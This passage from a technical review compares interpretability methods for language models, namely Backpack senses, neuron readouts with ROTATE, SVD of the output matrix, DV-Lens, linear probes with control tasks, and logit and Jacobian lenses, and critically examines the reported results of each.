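Suppose the embedding of "bank" is (1, 1). A head that multiplies the first entry by 1.5 and the second by −0.5 produces (1.5, −0.5), the first sense vector of the toy example. A head with the two factors swapped produces the second sense vector, (−0.5, 1.5).

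In a network whose only layer is an attention layer, the weighted sum of these vectors goes straight to the output matrix. Hewitt and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that such a network is a Backpack. The current token's own embedding is also added to the sum, as an extra sense with a weight of 1.

Stacking attention layers preserves this form if there is no normalisation between them. A second-layer head transforms whatever the first-layer heads copied, so each route through the heads has its own product of matrices, which maps each token to a fixed vector. But the number of routes grows too fast for anyone to read them all. With eight layers of eight heads, a route can use any one of the heads in each layer or bypass the layer, which gives $9^8$ routes, about 43 million.

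Skianis and colleagues tested the simpler version, with one vector per head. They confirmed that the formula reproduces a real attention layer's output to within 2 parts in 10 million. They computed the vectors for all 112 heads of their 14-layer Transformer and for the 64 heads of an 8-layer Transformer of the kind used in their Backpacks. The table compares how well the best single head and the best learned sense of the differential Backpack correlate with human similarity ratings.

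| Source of the vectors | Vectors per token | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | RG-65 | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of the 14-layer Transformer | 112 | 0.322 | 0.179 | 0.493 | 0.475 |
| Heads of the 8-layer Transformer | 64 | 0.365 | 0.249 | 0.559 | 0.552 |
| Learned senses | 16 | 0.441 | 0.337 | 0.726 | 0.731 |

The learned senses score higher than the heads on every test, even though choosing the best of 112 vectors gives the heads more chances of a lucky score. On SimLex-999, neither set of heads beats the Backpacks' plain embeddings, which scored 0.37.

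The heads have at least two disadvantages. Above the first layer, a head never receives raw embeddings when the model runs, so multiplying its matrices by an embedding shows how it would respond to an input it doesn't get. Each head also passes on only 64 numbers, an eighth of the hidden state's 512. A Backpack's sense network has neither restriction, and training adjusts its sense vectors to work directly with the output matrix.

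Skianis and colleagues also tried to rebuild the Transformer's output from these head contributions alone. The relative residual was 0.85, meaning that the part they could not reproduce was 85% as large as the output. They conclude that most of a Transformer does not fit the Backpack form. A large residual is unsurprising because the reconstruction leaves out the feed-forward layers, but it still shows that a trained Transformer does not already contain a Backpack that accounts for most of what it does.

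### Feed-forward neurons

Between its attention layers, a Transformer has feed-forward layers made of units called neurons. In recent models, each neuron has two vectors that read the hidden state $x$, a gate vector $g_i$ and an input vector $u_i$, and an output vector $w_i$ that it adds to the running sum. The layer adds

$$\sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i, \qquad a_i(x) = \sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

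where $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. This resembles a Backpack's weighted sum, with fixed vectors and context-dependent numbers, but the vectors belong to neurons instead of words. A readout of $w_i$ lists what the neuron promotes when it is active. To learn when that happens, one has to examine the two reading vectors or run the model.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) read output vectors this way in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* and showed that such a vector can act as an update that raises the probability of a small set of related words. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2023), by Dar, Geva and colleagues, also applied the projection to the weights of attention heads.

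Many neurons don't give a clean list, because a single output vector can mix several unrelated concepts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, looked for a statistic that would separate clean vectors from mixed ones, and settled on kurtosis. Kurtosis measures how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from a few extreme values. With $\mu$ and $s$ as the mean and standard deviation of the scores in a readout,

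$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \text{average of } \left(\frac{z_j - \mu}{s}\right)^4 - 3$$

The excess kurtosis of a vector's scores across the vocabulary is zero if the scores follow a bell curve. It would be −2 if half the vocabulary scored 10 and the other half 0, and about 995 if one token in a thousand scored 10 and the rest 0. A high value therefore means that the vector acts strongly on a few tokens and hardly at all on the others.

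They checked the idea on "concept vectors", output vectors that an earlier study had identified in two models with about 7 billion parameters. Removing one makes the model worse at producing knowledge about its concept. The median concept vector had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and higher than 95% in OLMo-7B. The comparison is partly circular, since concept vectors are known for their coherent word lists, which tend to have a few extreme scores. The training history of OLMo-2-7B is better evidence that kurtosis reflects learning. The kurtosis of its output vectors started near zero and rose sharply early in training, mainly in the middle and final layers.

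### Splitting a neuron with ROTATE

If a mixed vector combines several clean ones, a search for directions with high kurtosis might recover them. ROTATE, a method from Avrahamy and colleagues, runs this search for one neuron vector $w$ at a time, using only $w$ and the output matrix.

It starts from a random reflection, which turns $w$ into a new vector $v$ of the same length. It then adjusts the reflection by gradient descent to minimise

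$$L = -\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(z)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

where $z$ is the readout of $v$ and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals. The first term rewards a readout dominated by a few words. The second penalises $v$ for moving away from $w$, and it is essential. A reflection can turn a vector into any other vector of the same length, so without this penalty the search could return a direction that has nothing to do with the neuron.

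The result is one "vocabulary channel". ROTATE then masks the tokens with the most extreme scores so that they no longer count towards kurtosis, and searches again, 50 times in all. Without this masking, repeated searches mostly find the same direction. ROTATE also masks known glitch tokens from the start because their extreme scores would attract the search.

One neuron's output vector split into channels headed by "follow", "order" and "submission", while the channels of its reading vectors included instructions, loyalty and control. For another neuron, number 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the promoted words depend on the sign of the activation. Its activation is +2.76 on computer code with comparisons and minus signs, where its output channels promote "negative", "positive" and dashes. Its activation is −4.53 on "it wasn't until 1817 that the city", which reverses the lists and promotes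 words such as "wasn't", "until" and "waiting". As in a differential Backpack, someone who reads only the top of each list would miss the words that the neuron promotes when its activation is negative.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested ROTATE on 100 random neurons from each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Llama-3.1-8B. For each channel of a gate vector, a language model wrote a short description. Another prompt then produced 40 sentences that matched the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more strongly to the matching sentences.

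In a second test, a language model received a text that activated the neuron and had to pick, from five descriptions, the one for the matching channel. The comparison method split the same neurons using features from sparse autoencoders trained on the models' hidden states.

| Model and layer | Channels that pass: ROTATE | Autoencoder features | Chance | Texts matched: ROTATE | Autoencoder features | Chance |
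|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% | 55% | 44% | 20% |
| Llama, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% | 49% | 41% | 20% |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 55% | 42% | 20% |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% | 60% | 49% | 20% |

(Avrahamy and colleagues tried two ways of describing the autoencoder features, and the table gives the better one in each case.)

ROTATE does better in every row, but more than half of Gemma's channels fail the first test. Although ROTATE finds the channels from the weights alone, their descriptions aren't context-free, because the language model that wrote them saw texts that activate each channel as well as its top 50 words. The scores therefore measure both the channels and the texts. Descriptions written only from the word lists would test the readouts better.

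A plain-projection method took the top 50 words of a neuron's ordinary readout as one channel, the next 50 as another, and so on. Only 10% of these channels passed the first test, and the second test gave 4%, far below chance. But this is a harsh way to use a readout, because the later channels consist of words that the neuron barely affects. A head-to-head comparison of whole-neuron descriptions is a better indication. When the judge saw the neuron's strongest activations, descriptions based on ROTATE nearly tied with those based on a plain readout plus activating texts. The ROTATE descriptions did better on more moderate activations and on text from another source.

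### Whether the channels are really in the neuron

In 20 Gemma neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top words ranked outside the first 200 in the neuron's own readout, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that ROTATE finds words that plain projection misses. But randomly chosen words would also have a median rank near the middle, so the ranks alone can't show that the neuron has anything to do with those words.

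Four runs from different random starting points found largely the same channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matching pairs. This shows that the channels are stable properties of the neuron's vector and the output matrix together, but not that the model uses them.

The strongest evidence comes from removing channels. Avrahamy and colleagues assigned each text that activates a neuron to the gate channel most aligned with that text, then subtracted that channel from the gate vector. The neuron's activation fell to near zero on the texts assigned to that channel but hardly changed on texts assigned to other channels. Part of this contrast follows from the design, because the texts assigned to a channel are the ones on which subtracting it removes the most. But the design doesn't guarantee that the other texts would be almost unaffected, so that result suggests that the channels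 separate different uses of the neuron.

For output vectors, they inserted the vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat things, and measured the share of generated tokens that were among a channel's top 50. Removing the channel from the vector before inserting it cut this share by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel of the same neuron raised it by 14% to 24% on average, with wide variation. The model can evidently recover the channel's words from the vector. But the experiment inserted a greatly enlarged copy at the bottom of the network, while the neurons add their output in layers 4, 18 or 22, so it doesn't measure their effect on an ordinary prediction.

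ROTATE can find only what has a vocabulary-like form. Avrahamy and colleagues point out that it does not cover neurons that regulate the model's confidence or track positions in the text. The search needs no data but is still fairly slow, taking 3.8 hours on a high-end GPU for one Gemma layer and 6.7 hours for one Llama layer.

### The output matrix itself

One matrix in an ordinary Transformer has no later layers to distort its readout, namely the output matrix. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, inspects it through its singular value decomposition, which takes about five lines of code:

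$$W = U S V^\top$$

Here $W$ is the output matrix, the columns $v_i$ of $V$ are its singular directions, and $s_i$ measures how strongly $W$ stretches each one. Since $W v_i = s_i u_i$, the column $u_i$ of $U$ is the readout of $v_i$, apart from its scale. Miyashita listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the 30 strongest directions in three models. To measure how similar the tokens in each group were, he averaged the cosines between their output vectors.

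| Model | Direction | Highest-scoring tokens | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | punctuation, and, the, a, to, for | 0.30 |
| | 7 | INTERNAL, VALID, RESULT, REQUIRED | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | English words spelled with the long s (ſ), as printers did before the nineteenth century | 0.88 |
| | 2 | sauvages, actuels, complètes, religieuses | 0.61 |
| | 14 | Ironically, obviously, needlessly, inevitably | 0.28 |
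| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 | Korean characters | 0.64 |

Several directions in the Qwen model had top tokens that Miyashita considered too offensive to print.

He infers from these lists what each model was trained on. He argues that Gemma's training text must have included many digitised old books, and that these had a dominant influence on its output matrix. The first claim is plausible. A tokenizer's vocabulary consists largely of strings that were common in some body of text, so the long-s tokens suggest old books even without the decomposition.

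The claim of dominance is much weaker, because tokens that are rare in the training data can also form a tight cluster. Their output vectors receive similar small adjustments during training and may stay close together. The leading singular directions are also tied to token frequency, so the long-s words might just lie at the rare end of one. Miyashita had no access to any of the models' training data, so he could not check either explanation.

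The method also shows only one end of each direction. A singular direction has no natural sign, since reversing the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged, so which end counts as the top depends on the software. The other end may hold an equally coherent group of words. Because Miyashita did not subtract the average output vector first, the strongest direction may mostly reflect what all the tokens have in common, which has no effect on probabilities.

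His comparison of models before and after instruction tuning is more informative. Gemma's directions were almost identical in both versions. In Qwen, words from various languages replaced several groups of brackets and punctuation, but the groups of offensive words remained. This is good evidence that the offensive groups formed before instruction tuning and that tuning did not remove them from the output matrix. The comparison doesn't show whether the tuned model is likely to produce those words, because that depends on whether its hidden states ever point in that direction.

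Miyashita proposes the analysis as a routine safety check before a model's release. It is cheap enough for that, and a related score singled out a Chinese glitch token in GPT-OSS-120B that users had already reported. As an audit, though, it can only suggest what to test by running the model. (He also speculates that Google designed Gemma's matrix to make its output easier to control, but says plainly that he has no evidence for this.)

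### Including the later layers with DV-Lens

For every other matrix, a better readout has to account for the later layers. *DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026), short for "downstream vocabulary lens", does this with derivatives.

Consider one column $w_i$ of a weight matrix. On a text $x$, the model multiplies it by an activation $f_i(x)$ and adds it to the other columns. If the activation rises by a small amount $\epsilon$, the matrix's output changes by $\epsilon w_i$. The later layers then turn this change into a change in the final vector. For small changes, their combined effect is a matrix $J(x)$, called the Jacobian, whose entries state how much each number in the final vector changes for each number in the earlier one. The logits therefore change by

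$$\Delta z \approx \epsilon\, W J(x)\, w_i$$

Direct projection computes $W w_i$, which amounts to replacing $J(x)$ with the identity matrix, the one that leaves every vector as it is. In the toy example, the later layer added twice the first entry to the second, so

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and $J$ turns (1.5, −0.5) into (1.5, 2.5), as before.

With the Jacobian, DV-Lens can also read weights that direct projection can't handle. An attention head's query and key matrices add nothing to the running vector and affect only which tokens the head attends to. Their columns also often have the wrong length for the output matrix. But the logits still have a derivative with respect to these matrices, so DV-Lens can produce word lists for them too.

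### Why averaging makes the readout only partly context-free

The Jacobian depends on the text, because the later layers respond differently in different contexts. To get a single list per column, Cui and colleagues average it over a fixed set of prompts and use the average $\bar{J}$ for every column of the same matrix:

$$\bar{r}_i = W \bar{J}\, w_i$$

The resulting list doesn't change from one text to the next, and in that sense it is as fixed as a Backpack's readout. But computing it requires running the model on text, and a different set of prompts would give a different list. (Jacobian Lens, a related tool, applies the same averaging to hidden states.)

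An average can also describe a situation that never occurs. Suppose the later layer in the toy example responds in half of the prompts and does nothing in the other half. The average readout is then 2 for "river", 3 for "loan" and 2.5 for "the", which puts "loan" 1 point ahead of "river". But "loan" is 4 points ahead in half of the prompts and 2 points behind in the rest.

The activation adds a further dependence on context. A DV-Lens list reverses when the activation is negative, just as a sense's readout in a differential Backpack reverses when its weight is negative. Knowing the weight makes the Backpack's readout exact, but knowing the activation doesn't make the DV-Lens list exact, because the Jacobian for a particular text may differ from the average.

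### How well DV-Lens predicts changes in the logits

Cui and colleagues tested the predictions by making small changes along 720 weight directions in nine models and measuring how every logit moved. They compared the predicted and measured signs of the logit changes, and the lists of the 32 tokens whose logits rose most and the 32 whose logits fell most.

| Weights | Signs that agree | Overlap of the 32-token lists | Predicted tokens found among the actual top or bottom 128 |
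|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 97.6% | 31% | 53% |
| Key | 94.7% | 21% | 38% |
| Value | 98.8% | 41% | 65% |
| Attention output ($W_O$) | 99.2% | 54% | 74% |
| Feed-forward | 99.7% | 57% | 77% |
| All | 98.0% | 41% | 61% |

The paper's headline result is the sign agreement of 98.0%, but the overlap is more useful to a reader of word lists. On average, about 26 of the 64 tokens in each predicted list were also in the measured list. That is far more than chance would give, but most words in a predicted list are not among those the change affects most.

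Correctly predicting whether a token's logit rises or falls also doesn't establish whether the token becomes more likely, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If a change moves nearly all the logits in the same direction, a prediction can get nearly every sign right without identifying the words that matter.

Cui and colleagues present this as a test of the formula for a single text, before any averaging. Calculus guarantees close agreement for that formula once the change is small enough. If the test used single-text Jacobians throughout, the 98.0% mostly confirms that the calculation is correct and gives little evidence of how well an average predicts the effect in a new text.

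Accuracy increases with depth. From the earliest of the four sampled layers to the latest, sign agreement rose from 94.5% to almost 100%, and the overlap rose from 21% to 67%. Fewer layers follow a late column, so a linear approximation introduces less error. Direct projection should also work better in late layers for the same reason.

The main experiments compare DV-Lens's readouts with measured changes and with random directions, but they don't measure how much DV-Lens improves on direct projection. Its readouts had clearly higher kurtosis than those of random directions in all 21 models that Cui and colleagues examined, by 2.4 on average, though by only 0.3 for value matrices. The argument for including the later layers is sound, and the toy example shows that skipping them can reverse a list, but these experiments don't measure how often this happens in a real model.

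The lists vary in quality. One query column in Mistral-7B has forms of "field" at one end and forms of "complete" at the other. A feed-forward column has "terrain", "slope" and "landscape" opposite "grade". Other columns give mostly fragments, or unrelated words such as "display", "entertainment" and "Choice". Cui and colleagues chose these examples and say the examples don't indicate how many columns are readable.

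### Editing weights with DV-Lens

Cui and colleagues then used the averaged Jacobian to edit the weights themselves. For each of ten factual concepts, they averaged the output vectors of its words and subtracted the average for the other concepts. This gives a direction $s$ at the output. Multiplying by the transposed Jacobian carries it back to the matrix they want to edit:

$$d = \bar{J}^\top s$$

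The dot product of $d$ with a column measures how much that column favours the concept, after allowing for the later layers. Weakening the concept means subtracting from each selected column a multiple of its component along $d$. The same kind of subtraction removed "Apple" from the senses of "MacBook", but it used the output vector of "Apple" instead of $d$. Strengthening a concept means adding a multiple of $d$. A swap weakens one concept and strengthens another.

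They edited between 0.05% and 5% of the columns in 21 models and checked which answer each edited model gave. The results below are for edits to attention and feed-forward weights together, at the most successful setting, in cases where the unedited model had answered correctly.

| Edit | Successful cases | Share of columns edited |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the original concept | 61 of 66 | 5% |
| Strengthen a target concept | 28 of 66 | 0.1–0.2% |
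| Swap one for the other | 23 of 66 | 5% |

Weakening is the easiest to achieve, since almost any serious damage could stop a model from giving the right answer, so the paper includes a control that edits the same number of random columns. Strengthening and swapping test the readouts better because the model has to produce particular words. They worked in only 42% and 35% of cases, even with the setting chosen afterwards. The averaged Jacobian therefore contains information about how weights affect words, but edits based on it fail to produce a chosen answer more often than they succeed.

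Cui and colleagues also used the readouts to give each model a single score. They sorted the columns of each matrix into 32 groups with similar readouts, replaced every column with its group's average, and measured how much of the original weights was lost. Across 48 models, the ranking by this loss correlated with the ranking by benchmark results at 0.904.

Grouping the columns by their raw weights, without readouts, gave a correlation of 0.800. The uncertainty interval for the difference, −0.02 to 0.31, includes zero, so the readouts may add nothing. Model size may also explain part of the correlation. The models range from 135 million to about 14 billion parameters, larger models tend to do better on benchmarks, and 32 groups probably summarise a wide matrix less well than a narrow one.

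## Comparison with probes and readouts of contextual states

The sense readouts of "bank" list what the word can contribute to predictions in any text. They can't show which meaning it has in "the bank approved the loan", because the stored sense vectors are the same in every sentence. To find that out, we need the hidden states, which depend on context. Researchers can train a probe to detect a chosen property in them, or turn a hidden state into a list of words. Even when the result is correct, neither method shows whether the model uses the information.

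### How a linear probe works

Suppose we want to know whether a model's hidden states distinguish the two meanings of "bank". We collect sentences containing the word, label each one "money" or "water" by hand, run the model on them, and save the hidden state at "bank". We then train a small classifier on most of these examples and test it on the rest, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. A linear probe multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $A$, adds a vector $b$, and applies softmax:

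$$p = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ to give the right labels high probability. If the probe then labels new sentences correctly, the hidden states contain enough information to tell the meanings apart.

But the model may not use that information. Suppose the last hidden state in the toy model has a third entry, which is 1 when "bank" means a financial institution and −1 when it means a riverside. Suppose every output vector has a 0 in that position. A probe that reads the third entry will identify the meaning correctly every time, but changing the entry from 1 to −1 doesn't change any logit.

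The model's output layer has the same form as a linear probe, with the output matrix in place of $A$ and vocabulary tokens in place of labels. It is in effect a next-token probe trained as part of the model. Unlike an ordinary probe, it is used to make the model's predictions. A sense readout reuses the output matrix, so it needs no labels or further training.

### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed because of what the probe itself has learned. Most English words usually appear as one part of speech, so a probe that can identify each word could memorise its tag. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving probes a second task that they can solve only by memorising.

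They trained probes to predict 45 part-of-speech tags on about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically labelled text. The hidden states came from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built on recurrent networks instead of a Transformer. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in the same proportions as the real tags, and used it for every occurrence of the word. For example, "bank" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can predict these tags correctly only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag.

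Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it memorises nearly all the random ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Reducing it to 10 hidden units barely lowers its accuracy and makes it much more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably improve selectivity.

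Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property better. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but the second layer was more selective because the probe scored only 65.2% on random tags there, compared with 71.2% on the first. Words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe presumably relied more on information about grammar there. With a network of random weights run on top of ELMo's word vectors, the probe still scored 96.3% on real tags and 75.7% on random ones, so knowing the word is evidently enough for most of the task.

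These figures also count against Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe can learn a control task. The same linear probe scored from 65.2% to 75.7% on random tags, depending on the vectors it received. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection, after finding that control accuracy was substantially lower with a random model than with a trained one.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is to memorise each word's tag. A control task therefore doesn't test how well a probe can use context to separate the meanings of a word like "bank". Researchers still use control tasks to check for memorisation. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) built one for its part-of-speech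 probes.

Even a highly selective probe can't establish that the model uses a property. In the toy example, a probe could pass any selectivity test while reading an entry that no logit depends on.

### Properties that a word list can't express

A sense readout can't memorise labels because it uses none, but it can express a property only as a preference for some tokens over others. For example, no single token's score measures how noun-like "bank" is. Chen and Kim found grammatical information in Backpack senses as a pattern across whole classes of words, which a list of the ten highest-scoring tokens would miss. A probe trained on labelled examples could detect such a pattern directly.

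Some properties concern the relation between words and have no obvious word list. In "the bank approved the loan", "bank" depends grammatically on "approved". A probe can test for this kind of link, which a readout of "bank" can't do. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the link for each word. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of hidden states with a single matrix, found 89.0% of the links, and a non-linear one found 92.3%. The non-linear probe did even better on a control version with arbitrary links (93.0%), so its extra accuracy is hard to interpret.

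### Turning hidden states into word lists

The output matrix can also read hidden states from the middle of a Transformer. Zhang and colleagues credit this method, the logit lens, to a 2020 post by a writer known as nostalgebraist. Like a direct readout of weights, it skips the later layers.

Two other lenses insert a matrix to make up for the missing layers. The tuned lens trains one for each layer so that the resulting predictions match the model's final predictions. The Jacobian lens calculates one from derivatives, as DV-Lens does for weights. It comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For layer $\ell$, they define

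$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where $W$ is the output matrix and "norm" is the model's final normalisation. The average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Because it includes later positions, a word can score highly if the model might say it at some point, even if it is an unlikely next word. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

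All three lenses use a fixed matrix for each layer, but they apply it to a hidden state from one position in one text. The list a lens produces for "bank" in the loan sentence therefore describes only that occurrence.

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the model's middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. In Claude Opus 4.5, for the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 appeared in that order at successively later layers.

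They found that the logit lens agreed closely with the Jacobian lens in the last several layers and recovered much of the same content in earlier layers, though less reliably. The tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps. They developed a competing method, but this finding is plausible because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens's lists were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and its basic form can only identify concepts that are single tokens.

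### Testing whether the model uses what a lens finds

Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model to check that "spider" mattered to the answer. A token's lens vector is its row of $WJ_\ell$. They measured how much of the hidden state lay along each of the two tokens' lens vectors, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest unchanged.

In the toy vocabulary, the lens vectors at the last layer are the output vectors, (2, 0) for "loan" and (0, 2) for "river". The hidden state (1.1, −0.1) is 0.55 times the first vector minus 0.05 times the second. Swapping the coefficients 0.55 and −0.05 gives (−0.1, 1.1), which exchanges the logits of "loan" and "river". The algebra guarantees this result at the last layer, but at a middle layer the result depends on how later layers process the change.

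After the swap from "spider" to "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The vector for "ant" might already contain some of "6", in which case the swap could be inserting the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues compared these concept swaps with direct swaps of the answers and found that the concept swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model works from the concept to the answer.

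They also tested how much of a probe's direction affects the answer. For each intermediate concept, they averaged the hidden states from prompts that implied it and subtracted the average for all concepts. They then split this direction into a combination of up to 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance.

| Direction swapped | Answer changed as expected (90 prompts) |
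|---|---|
| The two concepts' own lens vectors | 60% |
| Lens part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens values held fixed | 6% |

The small part of the probe's direction that could be read as words therefore affected the answer much more than the rest did. The last row suggests that the rest worked largely by causing later layers to restore the concept in a readable form. The comparison somewhat favours the lens vectors, because they come from derivatives of the model's output. But a lens vector for "spider" is built from its effect on the word "spider", while the test measured whether the number of legs in the answer changed.

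A word on the list can still be irrelevant to what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language in the text. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in four tasks. Swapping it for another language changed the answer when the model had to name the language or, for example, one of its famous authors. The swap had almost no effect when the model continued the passage or checked whether it changed language partway through. The test used only eight passages, but the difference between the tasks was nearly total.

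The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continued text with a fixed line width, it broke lines in about the right place, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the model was asked for the line's length. The model also correctly supplied an adjective where the grammar required one, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the model was asked about parts of speech. A probe might well have found the property in both cases.

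### Three questions about "bank"

These methods answer different questions about the same word:

| Question | Method | What an answer looks like |
|---|---|---|
| What can "bank" contribute in any text? | Sense readout | One sense favours "loan" and another favours "river" |
| What does "bank" mean in this sentence? | Probe | "Money", from a set of labels chosen beforehand |
| | Lens | Words related to finance at this position and layer |
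| Does the model use that meaning here? | Swap or removal | The prediction changes, or it doesn't |

In a Backpack, multiplying a sense's readout by its weight gives the sense's exact effect in one text, as the removal tests confirmed. But the Transformer that sets the weights may also use the meaning of "bank" to adjust the weights on other words. Only changing the Transformer's hidden states could reveal this. In an ordinary Transformer, detecting any use of the meaning requires this kind of test.

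### Probing summed senses and hidden states

Skianis and colleagues compared how much information probes can find in a Backpack and in a Transformer. They probed the Transformer's hidden state and the Backpack's weighted sum of senses at each position. That sum depends on context, unlike the fixed sense vectors, which they didn't probe.

Linear probes predicted parts of speech in web text and whether a film review was positive. To test sentence similarity without training, Skianis and colleagues averaged the vectors in each sentence, took the cosine between the averages for each pair of sentences, and correlated the cosines with human ratings. In a fourth test, they grouped occurrences of ambiguous words and scored how well the groups matched the words' meanings, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

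| Vectors | Part of speech | Sentence similarity | Film reviews | Grouping by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 70M | 0.859 | 0.488 | 0.753 | 0.174 |
| Original Backpack, 70M | 0.844 | 0.372 | 0.718 | 0.151 |
| Differential Backpack, 70M | 0.815 | 0.495 | 0.731 | 0.174 |
| Original Backpack, 170M | 0.850 | 0.466 | 0.773 | 0.193 |
| Differential Backpack, 170M | 0.834 | 0.554 | 0.792 | 0.215 |
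| Transformer, 350M | 0.869 | 0.572 | 0.822 | 0.256 |
| Original Backpack, 350M | 0.855 | 0.476 | 0.786 | 0.194 |
| Differential Backpack, 350M | 0.844 | 0.539 | 0.792 | 0.204 |

On sentence similarity at 70 million parameters, the differential Backpack and the Transformer are effectively tied, since their scores differ by 0.007 and the standard error is 0.03. At 350 million, the Transformer scores higher on all four tests. Its lead on sentence similarity (0.572 to 0.539) is only about one standard error if the error is similar at that size, so the other tests are better evidence of its advantage. None of these models is strong at sentence similarity compared with SimCSE, which was designed for the task and scores 0.856 under the same procedure.

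The differential Backpack's clearest result is that it outperforms the original on sentence similarity at all three sizes. It does worse on parts of speech, also at all three sizes. Skianis and colleagues report no control task, so part of this gap could reflect how easily a probe can identify the current word, as with ELMo's two layers.

Skianis and colleagues say that adding a non-linear network after the sum does not improve any probe's results beyond noise. Yet in the 70-million-parameter differential model, it raised part-of-speech accuracy from 0.815 to 0.838, closing about half the gap to the Transformer. The linear sum may therefore make some grammatical information harder for a linear probe to find, even though it raises perplexity only slightly.

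Better prediction doesn't always mean better probe scores. The 8-layer Transformer's perplexity was 2.29 worse than the 14-layer model's, but its probe scores were almost the same, at 0.860 on parts of speech and 0.484 on sentence similarity.

### Senses and hidden states in ACROS

ACROS allows a closer comparison, because its senses and hidden states come from the same model. Cruz and Aji matched 7,253 words in context to dictionary definitions, and the added senses scored 64.95 against 63.75 for SmolLM2's own hidden states, a lead of about 87 words. They found the lead statistically reliable, but conclude that SmolLM2 already had the information and that ACROS only makes it easier to reach. The best support for this conclusion is that ACROS compared just 32 activations per word, while a hidden state has 960 numbers. A correct match for "bank" in the loan sentence still can't show that SmolLM2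 uses the meaning to predict the next word.

Cruz and Aji also compared sense edits with hidden-state edits as ways to steer the model towards suitable substitutes for a word. For the hidden state, they searched for the single entry and direction of change that most favoured the substitutes people had given, and they limited the size of the change to match the sense edit. Both methods had access to the human answers.

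| Edit | Average change in log-probability of substitutes | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Best sense | +0.00164 | 0.00000057 |
| Best entry of the hidden state | +0.01024 | 0.0000177 |

Editing the hidden state was about 6.2 times as effective but had about 31 times the KL divergence. Cruz and Aji take this as evidence that senses allow more precise edits. However, the hidden-state edit was much stronger, and the KL divergence of a small edit grows with the square of its size. Making the hidden-state edit 6.2 times smaller would match the benefit of the sense edit and divide the KL divergence by about 39. The result would be 0.00000046, slightly less than the sense edit's 0.00000057, so the senses have no advantage on this measure at equal benefit.

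The same holds for Cruz and Aji's example, the word "charge". The hidden-state edit helped the substitutes about 7 times as much as the other edit, but its KL divergence was about 45 times as large. If it were scaled down to give the same benefit, its KL divergence would again be slightly lower than the other edit's.

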